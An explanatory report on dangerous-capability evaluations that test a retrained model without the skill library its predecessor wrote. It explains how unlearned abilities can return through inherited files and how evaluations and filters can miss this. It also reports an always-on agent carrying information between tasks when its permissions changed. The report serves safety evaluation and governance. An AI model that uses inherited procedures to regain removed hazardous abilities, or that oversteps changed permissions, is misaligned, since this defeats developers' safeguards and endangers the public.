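# Dangerous-capability evaluations that leave out a model's inherited skill library

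## What skill libraries and dangerous-capability evaluations are

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Many agents now keep skills, which are reusable written procedures, often with scripts, that they load while working. The collection of skills an agent can load is its skill library. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do tasks that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

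Suppose a developer tests model A and finds that it can break into a common type of company network without help. Staff have been using A for security work, and A has saved the procedures that worked, along with scripts, to a shared folder. The developer retrains A to remove the ability, producing model B, and runs the same test on B with an empty folder. B cannot break in, and the developer releases it. In deployment, every session of B starts with the shared folder attached, and A's procedures are still in it. The developer has not measured what B can do with A's files.

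In this example, A is the author model, which wrote the skills, and B is the executor model, which now uses them. The folder is an inherited library because an earlier model wrote at least part of it and people kept it in use with a new one. B's isolated score is its result on a test with no skill library and no stored records of past work. Its joint score would be its result on the same test with a specified library and memory attached. The example is hypothetical. No published study appears to have tested a retrained model on hazardous tasks with its predecessor's library, so the evidence comes from studies of the separate steps.

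### From Voyager to SKILL.md

Skill libraries for language-model agents go back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. It queried GPT-4 as a black box and stored what it learned as programs. This left the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, unchanged.

The agent prompts GPT-4 to propose a task suited to its current state in the game and write a program for it. The agent runs the program, then has GPT-4 revise the code using the error messages and feedback from the game. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task is done. If it is, the agent adds the program to the library, indexed by a numerical representation of its description. If the task is still not done after four rounds, the agent moves on to another one. For each new task, the agent searches the index and puts the five closest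 matches into GPT-4's prompt. New programs can call old ones, so the agent can build complex programs from simple ones.

Wang and colleagues then placed the agent in a fresh world with four unfamiliar tasks and three attempts at each. With its library, the agent completed all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without the library, it completed 11 and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, which completed four of the 12 attempts with it and none without it. This showed that the procedures could be used in a different harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, loads skills and memory, and runs its actions. However, the sample was very small, and both agents used GPT-4, so the test did not show transfer to a different model.

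Most skills now take a plainer form, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes as a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *SkillBuffBench* that every major harness now ships with skills. Their paper presents the design of a benchmark and does not yet report results.

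A skill's folder must contain a file named SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, that file opens with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters covering what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow in any format. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents, templates and data. The writer may add an author and a version number, but the standard has no field for the model that wrote the skill. A library that has passed through several generations of models therefore might not show which model wrote each skill.

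The harness loads skills in stages to save space in the context, the text that a model can read at one time. When a session starts, it scans its skill folders and places only the names and descriptions in the context, which takes roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If the model decides from a description that a skill fits the task, it reads the full SKILL.md file, then opens the skill's other files as needed. Anthropic's example is a skill for filling in PDF forms, which includes a Python script that extracts every form field. The model can run that script without reading either the script or the PDF. For a step like this, the executor model only needs to recognise when to run the code, because the code does the same thing whichever model runs it.

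### How a library grows and ages

People still write most skills by hand, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026). Agents also produce skills by extracting procedures from records of successful runs, by trial and error, as Voyager did, or by combining existing skills into larger ones. Anthropic advises users to ask its model Claude to record what worked and common mistakes in a skill. It hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Research systems already do much of this. The agent in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) writes skills in Anthropic's format, checks them before reuse and stores a usage history with each. When a skill has no automatic tests, the agent uses weaker checks, such as trial runs in an isolated environment.

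*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on changing skill libraries, 103 of them from 2026, and divided a library's life into eight stages. A system gathers evidence from the agent's work, proposes a new skill or an edit, and verifies it before admitting it to the library. It then stores the skill, retrieves it for later tasks, and repairs or removes it as it ages. Some systems also transfer skills into a model's weights or to other agents. The last stage is governance, which covers recording where each skill came from and being able to undo changes.

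Admission determines which skills later models will find in the library. The usual checks at this stage test whether a skill works, so a working procedure for a hazardous task can easily pass. Li points out that libraries go stale as tasks, tools, underlying models and safety constraints change. A skill that was acceptable under earlier rules stays in the library until someone checks it again under the new ones.

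How much skills help depends on the task, but the effect can be large. Dong and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks, where skills that people had selected produced a mean gain of 16.6 percentage points.

### Memory, tools and weights

Persistent memory is a set of records of past work that an agent stores and can read in later sessions. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that has both persistent memory and a skill library. The agent operates a microscope that images surfaces with a very fine tip. Its memory holds findings, such as that a sequence of motor movements is safe on one sample but dangerous on another, while its skills are general procedures, such as how to condition the tip. The agent updates both as it works, and its memory had 40 entries by the end of the experiments.

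The boundary between skills and memory depends on content, not file type. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) proposes storing memory as one more skill, in the same format and with the same staged loading. Memory can also contain procedures. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish factual memory from experiential memory, which improves an agent's problem-solving as it completes more tasks. Experiential memory comes close to a skill. They also count memory held inside a model's parameters, but here the term covers only records outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, reads an instruction file at the start of every session and reloads notes that the agent wrote for itself. An evaluator who empties the skill folder but leaves these notes in place does not get an isolated score, because the notes may contain the same procedures.

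A tool performs an operation, while a skill describes how to use such operations to carry out a class of tasks. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a skill may consist of instructions to search the relevant code, run the tests and summarise the changes, and the tools are the search program and test runner that the agent uses to follow them. Li counts the same Python function as a skill when the agent itself proposes, revises and maintains it, and as a tool when somebody else supplies it ready-made.

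Abilities in a model's weights are present whenever it runs, and developers alter them by training, whereas abilities in files are present only when the harness makes the files available and the model uses them. Anyone with access can read, copy, edit or delete the files. The files also persist, and Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an agent may replay a procedure from one successful run in a situation it no longer fits. They coded 435 works on persistent agent state and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving that state than to governing, recovering or giving it up.

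### What the evaluations measure

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Evaluators cannot test for harm on that scale directly, so they set tasks that stand in for steps towards it and score how many the system completes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists the abilities of concern, including cyber-offence, deception, acquiring weapons, building new AI systems and self-proliferation, in which a model could copy itself elsewhere and keep itself running.

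Developers use a score to make a decision by comparing it with a threshold, the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on this level while designing the test rather than argue over it after the results are in. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether to deploy. Under the 2025 rules, as summarised in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, for external release, safeguards against misuse.

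The process can move quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that a few days of internal tests on the company's upcoming model Astra, together with expert assessments, had left it unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed that evidence among the reasons for strengthening the company's monitoring and containment of models during training. A developer that instead finds a model below the threshold can release it without the extra safeguards, which is how B reached its users in the opening example.

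Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do. A model that refuses to help with a break-in may still be able to carry one out. Shevlane and colleagues leave the question of what a model is inclined to do to alignment evaluations, including whether it resists malicious users who want its dangerous abilities. As a rule of thumb, they advise treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims itself.

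Evaluators therefore have to get past refusals and poor prompts to find out the full extent of what a model can do. This effort is called elicitation. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), names prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and tool use as the methods. Weak elicitation gives low scores. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, accordingly treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on ability.

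*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". An empty skill folder is one such configuration. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues recommended studying models both with and without the external tools, other models and filters they are used with. Their reasoning also covers a library written by an earlier model, though their examples do not include one.

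### Three changes to a model

A developer who finds a hazardous ability in a model can respond in several ways. Unlearning changes the trained model's weights so that it no longer shows selected knowledge or abilities. Researchers test the result on a forget set, which the model should now fail, and a retain set, which it should still answer correctly. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the model may keep the underlying ability. Replacement swaps the model for a new version with its own weights. The new version may lack the ability because its developer left relevant material out of the training data, or it may be more capable overall.

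The procedure in the opening example would be the same for any of these, and it would leave the shared folder in the same state. Training changes a model's weights, and replacement points the harness at different weights. Neither changes the skill or memory files, so at the next session the harness scans the same folders and presents the same descriptions to the new model. The files change only if an engineer, an automatic maintenance process or the agent itself edits or deletes them. Even then a copy can survive. Ding and colleagues describe deletion requests that spread only partly through a system as a typical problem of agents with lasting state.

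Editing an agent's memory files can remove an ability stored in them. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) spent 30 hours in a simulated world and wrote what they learned into memory files. The world starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but almost all of the 13 agents discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces more blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and compared the edited agent with the intact one over five one-hour runs on each of four goals. The edited agent built two towers on average, the number that the starting blocks allow, while the intact agent built six. Scores on the other three goals did not change. The experiment tested only one technique in one agent, and the one-hour runs gave the agent little time to rediscover it.

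## Why testing a retrained model alone can understate risk

The argument that a retrained model's isolated score can understate the risk of releasing it has four premises:

- In deployment, the harness attaches the old library to the new model.
- The library contains working procedures for the ability that the developer removed.
- The new model can find those procedures and follow them.
- The developer relies on the isolated score when deciding whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

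Old skill libraries tend to stay in use. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that changes to skill libraries accumulate indefinitely. They write that a developer can roll back a bad update to a model's weights, whereas a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads. If the developer instead gives the retrained model an empty library, its score when tested alone describes it fairly at first. The score becomes less accurate as the model writes its own skills, and it doesn't apply if a customer attaches a saved copy of the earlier model's library.

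If the library contains nothing hazardous, attaching it should make little difference to B's score on hazardous tasks. Maintenance may also have removed a dangerous procedure from the library. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert skills for thirty rounds without any tasks, test results or other feedback. To find out what each model would write unaided, they also had it draft ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. After thirty rounds, the rewritten skills retained 84.2% of the expert content that appeared in all ten drafts, compared with 23.1% of the content that appeared in none.

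Rewriting A's library would not reliably rid it of a procedure that B has unlearned. B's own drafts would probably omit the procedure, so it might gradually disappear from the library. But in the part of the study where skills came with scripts, the models rewrote only the documents, and a script can preserve a procedure after the text around it has changed. A maintenance process that tests each edit would also tend to keep procedures that work.

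If B never opens the relevant skill, or opens it but cannot carry it out, its joint score stays close to its isolated score. Safety then depends on B being bad at using A's files. A clearer description, a better search function or a more capable successor could raise the joint score without any change to the files.

A developer can avoid the error by testing B with the library or by applying the stronger safeguards whatever the score. B would be just as capable with A's files, but the developer would have accounted for that in the decision.

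### A worked example

Let S(model, library) be the percentage of test tasks that a model completes with a given library. The harness (tools, instructions, time limit and number of attempts) stays fixed. The isolated score is S(model, none). The table continues the example of models A and B, using invented scores and an invented risk threshold of 30.

| Model | Library | Invented score | Compared with the threshold of 30 |
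|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 60 | Above |
| A | A's library | 75 | Above |
| B | None | 15 | Below |
| B | A's library | 42 | Above |
| B | A library B wrote itself | 22 | Below |

Retraining lowered the isolated score from 60 to 15, so B passes when tested alone. With A's library, B scores 42 and fails. The library adds 27 points, or 60% of the 45 points that retraining removed. Retraining still lowered the score when both models had A's library, from 75 to 42, but this drop of 33 points is smaller than the drop in the isolated tests.

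Some of the 27 points would come from having any library at all. B gains 22 − 15 = 7 points from skills it wrote itself, which leaves 42 − 22 = 20 points due to inheritance. An evaluator who tested B only with a fresh library it had built itself would record a score of 22 and pass the model. The comparison is fair only if B had as much practice as A when writing its library. Otherwise, A's library may be better just because A had more practice.

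The release decision depends on the total score of 42, but the sources of that score matter when the developer chooses a remedy. Here, replacing A's files with B's own would bring the score back to 22, below the threshold.

Real scores have followed a similar order on harmless tasks. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that control robots, reports that GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% on a set of simulated tasks with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that Claude Opus 5 wrote. The comparison did not involve unlearning.

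One experiment gives a reason to expect the same order after unlearning. When Guo and colleagues restored the lost content that models had not produced in their own drafts, agents recovered most of their lost success on SkillsBench. Restoring the rest of the lost content helped about half as much. A skill's value therefore lies largely in what its user would not have written. Unlearning increases the amount of such content, because B can no longer write procedures that A could. The skills in the experiment came from human experts, so applying the result to skills from an earlier model is an inference.

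### How removed knowledge returns through context

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a model can use knowledge even after a developer has removed it from the weights. It can do so through in-context learning, a language model's ability to do a new task from a description in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

In their notation, a developer starts with a model M and identifies impermissible knowledge X̂. An unlearning method u produces a new model, M̂ = u(M, X̂). They claim that an adversary can find a prompt for which

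M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

A model that has undergone unlearning responds to the forbidden material much as the original model did when the right text is added to its prompt. The term "ununlearning" covers this effect, as well as cases where the added text supplies knowledge the model never learned.

Suppose a model knows six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. These features are axioms, and the concepts the model builds from them are theorems. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger, while something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If the developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly, the model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about it. Removing the features as well would prevent this, but it would also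 damage what the model knows about zebras. The same conflict arises for a developer who wants a model to answer high-school chemistry questions but not to help make bombs.

Exact unlearning guarantees a model indistinguishable from one never trained on the forbidden data, but such a model can still learn what a tiger is from a definition. No unlearning method can remove knowledge of tigers more completely than never training on them, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that better unlearning alone cannot prevent a model from regaining knowledge this way.

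They recommend filtering what goes into and comes out of the model, though they expect filters to have limits too, partly because the meaning of a request depends on its context. A developer could instead teach the model that certain knowledge is off limits. That requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and an adversary may get around the restriction by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces.

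*UnUnlearning* argues from examples and reports no experiments. Later tests support its main point but show that the unlearning method matters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data without text about dangerous biology, which comes close to exact unlearning. The models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They were less able to do so when the researchers added circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

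In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that six unlearning methods all made models worse at using removed facts when the prompt supplied them again. In one small model, the drop ranged from 15.5% to 100%. They treat this as a defect because a user may legitimately paste in personal records that a developer had to remove from the weights. They added a training term that restored the ability almost completely. A developer who adopts such a fix to make a model more useful could also make it better at using an inherited skill library.

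*UnUnlearning* assumes an adversary who works out what to put in the prompt. With an inherited skill library, the original model already wrote that text while it still had the ability, and the harness supplies it to the new model when a task matches. The user may not know that the developer removed anything. A filter that checks only users' requests would miss the procedure, because it comes from a file and the request can look ordinary.

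*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines successful unlearning for a whole agent: the most removed knowledge that anyone can recover through its weights, memory or tools must stay below a chosen limit. By this definition, an agent may not have unlearned even if its model, tested alone, fails every forget-set question.

### Procedures and facts

The tiger example concerns a definition, while a skill describes how to do something. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) traces how cognitive scientists later recast this distinction as one between declarative and procedural knowledge. A tennis player can learn the correct serving technique as explicit facts, but needs practice to serve with the right timing and precision.

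A skill file describes a procedure, but it reaches the model mostly as text. *Think with Skills* (2026) points out that the agent must still decide when each skill applies, connect the output of one to the input of another, and put the steps in a workable order. Understanding an instruction and carrying it out reliably are separate challenges for a language model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) similarly distinguishes access to knowledge from the ability to act on it, and presents skills as a way to narrow the gap.

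A model that receives a missing fact can often answer by repeating it, but it has more chances to fail when it carries out a procedure. If a task has ten steps and the model completes each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it finishes the task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a reliable script performs six of the steps, only four depend on the model, and the probability rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

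Written procedures also include guidance that a factual passage may leave out. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares a paragraph describing how to deploy software with a skill for the same job. The skill gives the agent actions in order, constraints, and known mistakes to avoid. *SoK* (2026) explains that an agent without a stored skill has to work out the procedure from scratch within its limited context. A skill can therefore make the agent more reliable at tasks it could sometimes do without one.

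Tests of factual knowledge can therefore overstate or understate what B can do. B might answer a question correctly when its context contains the answer, yet fail partway through a twenty-step procedure. It might also fail every network-intrusion question in a forget set but still complete an intrusion by running A's scripts.

### Objections

Some abilities may depend on tacit knowledge, which people hold but documents do not fully capture. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this is true of designing nuclear weapons, based on historical records and designers' recollections. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented, and developing them again would partly mean reinventing them. By analogy, A's weights would hold the tacit knowledge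 and its skill files would be the documents. Retraining would destroy that knowledge, leaving B with instructions it could not use.

This objection holds only if retraining removes the know-how. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes small chess models that had learned to keep their king safe. Researchers suppressed the skill with gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains a model away from selected answers. The skill largely returned within 12 steps of further training, even though that training left out the moves that would have taught it directly. Models that had never learned the skill barely improved. This suggests the skill had stayed in the weights, though further training is a different test from reading a skill file.

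B would also keep general abilities, such as reading error messages and correcting code, because the developer wants to preserve them. Some practical expertise can also be put into words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, a skill people usually learn through hands-on work.

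The robot experiments still give the objection some support. Wang and colleagues found that libraries added an average of 3.0 points where models scored below 30% without one, and 12.0 points where they scored between 30% and 80%. B's invented gain of 27 points from a base of 15 is much larger than the low-end average. The weak models in the experiments had to write their own libraries and saved little of value, whereas B would start with files from a stronger author. But the weak models also rarely reused what they had saved, and B might do the same. The objection is strongest for work that depends on physical technique and weakest where a script can complete most of the task.

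The library's contents may already be public. O'Brien and colleagues note that when a model can find harmful information with a search tool, the model probably gives a person little extra help, because the person could use the same tool directly. If A's skill only restates a public tutorial, removing it would achieve little.

That would be a reason to test B with web access, since users will have it. If B can reach 42 by searching the web, its isolated score of 15 is still misleading, and the library is only one of the causes. The library's own contribution is the difference between B's score with web access alone and its score with web access plus A's files. This difference could be substantial even when the topic is public, because A may have chosen among conflicting instructions, repaired scripts that failed and recorded details of a particular private network. A person with a search engine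 would have to redo that work, while B could run the finished procedure.

Another proposal treats the skill library itself as the hazard. An evaluator would test the library once with the strongest available executor and, if the score stayed below the threshold, clear it for every weaker model. The developer could then change models without a new round of tests each time.

However, a library's contribution can be hard to see when the executor is strong. Suppose the executor completes 85% of the tasks alone and 86% with A's library. The score is far too high for evaluators to declare the library safe. The library seems to add almost nothing, but the same files could raise B's score from 15% to 42%. In the robot study, the average gain was only 0.9 points where models already scored above 80%.

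How much a skill library helps also depends on the match between the model that wrote it and the model that uses it. *SkillCommit* (2026) tested one small model with libraries written by two other models. The small model's average accuracy rose by 26.28 points with the library from a model in its own family and by 20.78 points with the other. B is a retrained version of A, so it might follow A's files better than a stronger model from another company would.

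Inspecting the library is still worthwhile, because deleting a dangerous procedure removes it for every later model. But *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may be able to rebuild a deleted skill from logs, memory entries or cached files. The library also keeps changing, so an inspection covers only the version the evaluator saw.

Isolated tests make models easier to compare because an empty folder is the same for everyone, whereas libraries differ between customers and change from day to day. Regulators who want to rank models and researchers who track progress over several years have good reason to keep the isolated score. But an empty folder does not remove differences between harnesses. Wang and colleagues ran five language models in three coding tools and describe the results as comparisons of model-and-tool pairs.

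Rankings can also change once models have libraries. On the hardest set of simulated robot tasks, GPT-5.6-sol beat another model, Kimi-k3, by 46.9% to 30.1% when neither had a library. When each used its own library, Kimi-k3 led by 51.9% to 42.4%. A release decision concerns a particular model with particular files, so the developer of B needs to know how B scores with A's library, even if no other model has a comparable figure.

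## What developers and regulators test today

Developers of large AI models report their tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Their safety frameworks set out when they test and how the results affect a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for its flagship model, describes the tools Astra had in many of the dangerous-capability tests but does not mention a skill library or memory carried over from an earlier model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for a test with such a library. A European code of practice nearly requires one when the developer knows that the library is in use, though it does not mention skill libraries.

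The card does not report a joint score for Astra and its inherited files, though OpenAI may have tested the two together without publishing the results.

### What the rules ask for

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For the most capable models, the Code asks signatories to elicit abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers realistically could. Their tests must also match the setting in which they expect people to use the model, for example by using equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software and instructions around a model). That setting includes systems planned for the new model. It also includes systems already used with similar models, if the developer knows about them and cannot rule out the same use of the new one.

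Suppose B's developer runs the harness that attaches A's folder. Because the developer knows about this arrangement and plans to keep it, it has a strong reason under the Code to test B with the folder attached. An objection that scaffolding means software, not accumulated files, would be weak, because the folder holds scripts that the harness offers to the model in every session. The case is different for a library on a customer's private server, because the developer may not know it exists.

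Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the Code among the rules that the company's compliance framework covers. For companies like this, the question is more how far they think "expected use" extends than whether they accept the duty.

Google's framework, dated 17 April 2026, defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When its evaluators test how close a model is to one of these levels, they "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding" and extra computing power in order to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model" as well as the model itself. Those systems plausibly include an agent with an inherited skill library. But this is a stated aim, and the evaluators decide which additions are appropriate, so the framework allows them to test a model together with its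 library but doesn't require it.

Google runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It runs another on a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, the company looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its risk tests.

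B has lost an ability and gained none, so it would probably not trigger a new assessment. A's classification would then presumably carry over, and B would keep A's safeguards. A problem arises if the developer reassesses B to relax those safeguards. Google treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm, but B might possess those capabilities when A's files are attached.

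A second gap is that Google checks for changes in capability when it finishes a round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, but a library can grow for months without one. The framework allows for progress between assessments by setting alert thresholds that flag a model before it reaches a critical level. Whether this margin is wide enough depends on how much a library adds. In the worked example, where the risk threshold was 30, an alert threshold of 25 would still have missed B, whose isolated score was 15. Google also says it tries to learn from monitoring after release, which might reveal the problem once people are using the system.

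### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers, in voluntary draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The second version of the guidance appeared in January 2025. Google's framework applies the same idea to release decisions, on the reasoning that a release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. For its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind built its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios around the additional harm the model's help could cause, and called its estimates highly uncertain.

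An inherited library makes the baseline hard to choose. In the worked example, A's files add 27 points to B's score. But if users already had A with the same files, they had a system that scored 75, and replacing A with B lowers the risk. Both calculations are correct. The second is a reason for releasing B in A's place, but not for giving B weaker safeguards than A had. It doesn't apply if the developer had restricted A to vetted customers, because most of B's users never had access to the system that scored 75.

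### What the model had in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and below "High" for AI self-improvement, which covers the ability to speed up AI research. The company says it tried several elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but it calls the results a lower bound, partly because "different forms of scaffolding could elicit behaviors beyond what we observed". That caveat covers a missing skill library but doesn't indicate how much the library might add.

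The set-ups varied widely from test to test:

| Test | Task | What the model had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-led assessment | Attack a browser and an operating system | OpenAI's Codex harness, up to 64 subagents, web access, source code, debuggers and disassemblers |
| ExploitGym | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | Source code, a compiled target, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, in an offline environment |
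| AAV capsid prediction | Predict how well altered viral shells package | 5,000 labelled sequences, Python and web search |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model by training it | One graphics processor, internet access, stored datasets and five hours |

The expert-led assessment most closely resembled how people use coding agents. Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding harness, and could delegate work to subagents. Since major harnesses come with skills, evaluators could presumably have loaded a library. OpenAI instead describes a minimal research environment with a few common tools and a prompt stating the goal. The test was meant to measure what the model could do alone, which a library of other people's attack methods would have prevented. For the same reason, OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer Astra any knowledge or ideas.

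Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The procedure Astra started from in this second stage is the closest thing to a stored skill in the published cyber tests, although the same model wrote and used it. Without a run that started from scratch on the official release, we can't tell how much time the earlier work saved.

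In ExploitBench, another of OpenAI's cyber tests, models try to exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Astra received the description and patch for one flaw but failed to produce a working attack. It then recalled a different flaw from its training, used it to sketch a technique, and gained the ability to run arbitrary code. OpenAI reports this as possible contamination, meaning that Astra's exposure to old flaws in training may have inflated its score of 100%. Unlearning could remove such a memory from the weights, but a skill file could still supply the technique.

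Safety training makes Astra refuse some questions that it could answer, so OpenAI also calculates a biology score that counts every refusal as a success. On a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, this raised the result from 63.33% to 90.00%, past the threshold of 80%. For the tests tied to its highest biology threshold, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse. Neither method would correct for an absent skill library, because an evaluator cannot tell from a failed task whether a stored procedure would have let the model complete it.

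### An always-on agent with the model's old ratings

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added to the card an appendix about dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra. A dot handles recurring work and follows up across ChatGPT, email, text messages and Slack. The system is persistent, and OpenAI tested parts of it as such.

The company reran selected alignment tests in the dots harness or with simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year. It also wrote new tests, including one in which a dot completes a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. The dot's permissions often change along the way without notice. Graders flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% with ten. They found no severe violations. The result concerns conduct rather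 than dangerous ability, but it shows that a test's outcome can depend on how much work came before it.

OpenAI also checked its safeguards in the new harness, where they blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity, compared with 85% in the Codex harness. For biological and cyber capabilities, however, the appendix repeats Astra's existing ratings and refers readers to the tests in the main card.

Reusing the cyber rating makes little difference because Astra is already at "Critical", the top of OpenAI's scale. In biology it is one level lower, at "High". A library could matter most in self-improvement, where Astra is still below "High". It scored 78.05% on a test of finding real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which was under the company's indicative threshold. An agent with stored notes on how earlier bugs arose might do better. The appendix includes no separate self-improvement rating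 for dots.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) contains a plainer example of a test narrower than the product. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI evaluated the single agent unless it stated otherwise. Readers can at least see this difference and allow for it.

### Anthropic's comparisons with stronger models

Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block dangerous biology and cyber tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. The company tests Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what ordinary users will experience. Unless it notes otherwise, it uses the final snapshot, a copy of the model saved at the end of training. It also has a helpful-only version without safeguards. These rules specify which weights and safeguards an evaluator tests,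 but not which files the harness attaches.

Anthropic has also used a stronger model as a reference point for a weaker one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opened its risk summary by saying that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi objected that Anthropic had used the stronger Mythos as a reason to skip some manual testing of Opus 4.8, but he accepted that Opus 4.8 did not add substantially to weapons risks in a world that would soon have Mythos as well.

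The comparison is reasonable as long as the weaker model stays weaker in use. It may not, because skill files can be shared more widely than the model that wrote them. If vetted users had a restricted model write procedures and then shared the files, people with access only to the weaker model could run those procedures. The developer would have cleared the weaker model by comparing two isolated scores, even though the public already had part of the stronger model's ability in those files. There appears to be no published case of this. It would require both a leak and a library that works across models, and both are easier to imagine for scripts than for general advice.

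### What outside evaluators disclose

External testers mostly receive a model and build their own environment around it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mainly covers general-purpose language models. The institute chose the frontier models that people were most likely to deploy in high-stakes applications, plus some open-source models. A language model is a natural unit for tracking progress from 2022 to 2025, the period the report covers, but it is only one part of an agent that works from stored files.

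OpenAI's card reports several external tests of Astra. Irregular, a security company, ran three sets of cyber challenges in closed test environments without public internet access. On the set that uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. The card's summaries of both organisations' tests do not mention stored skills.

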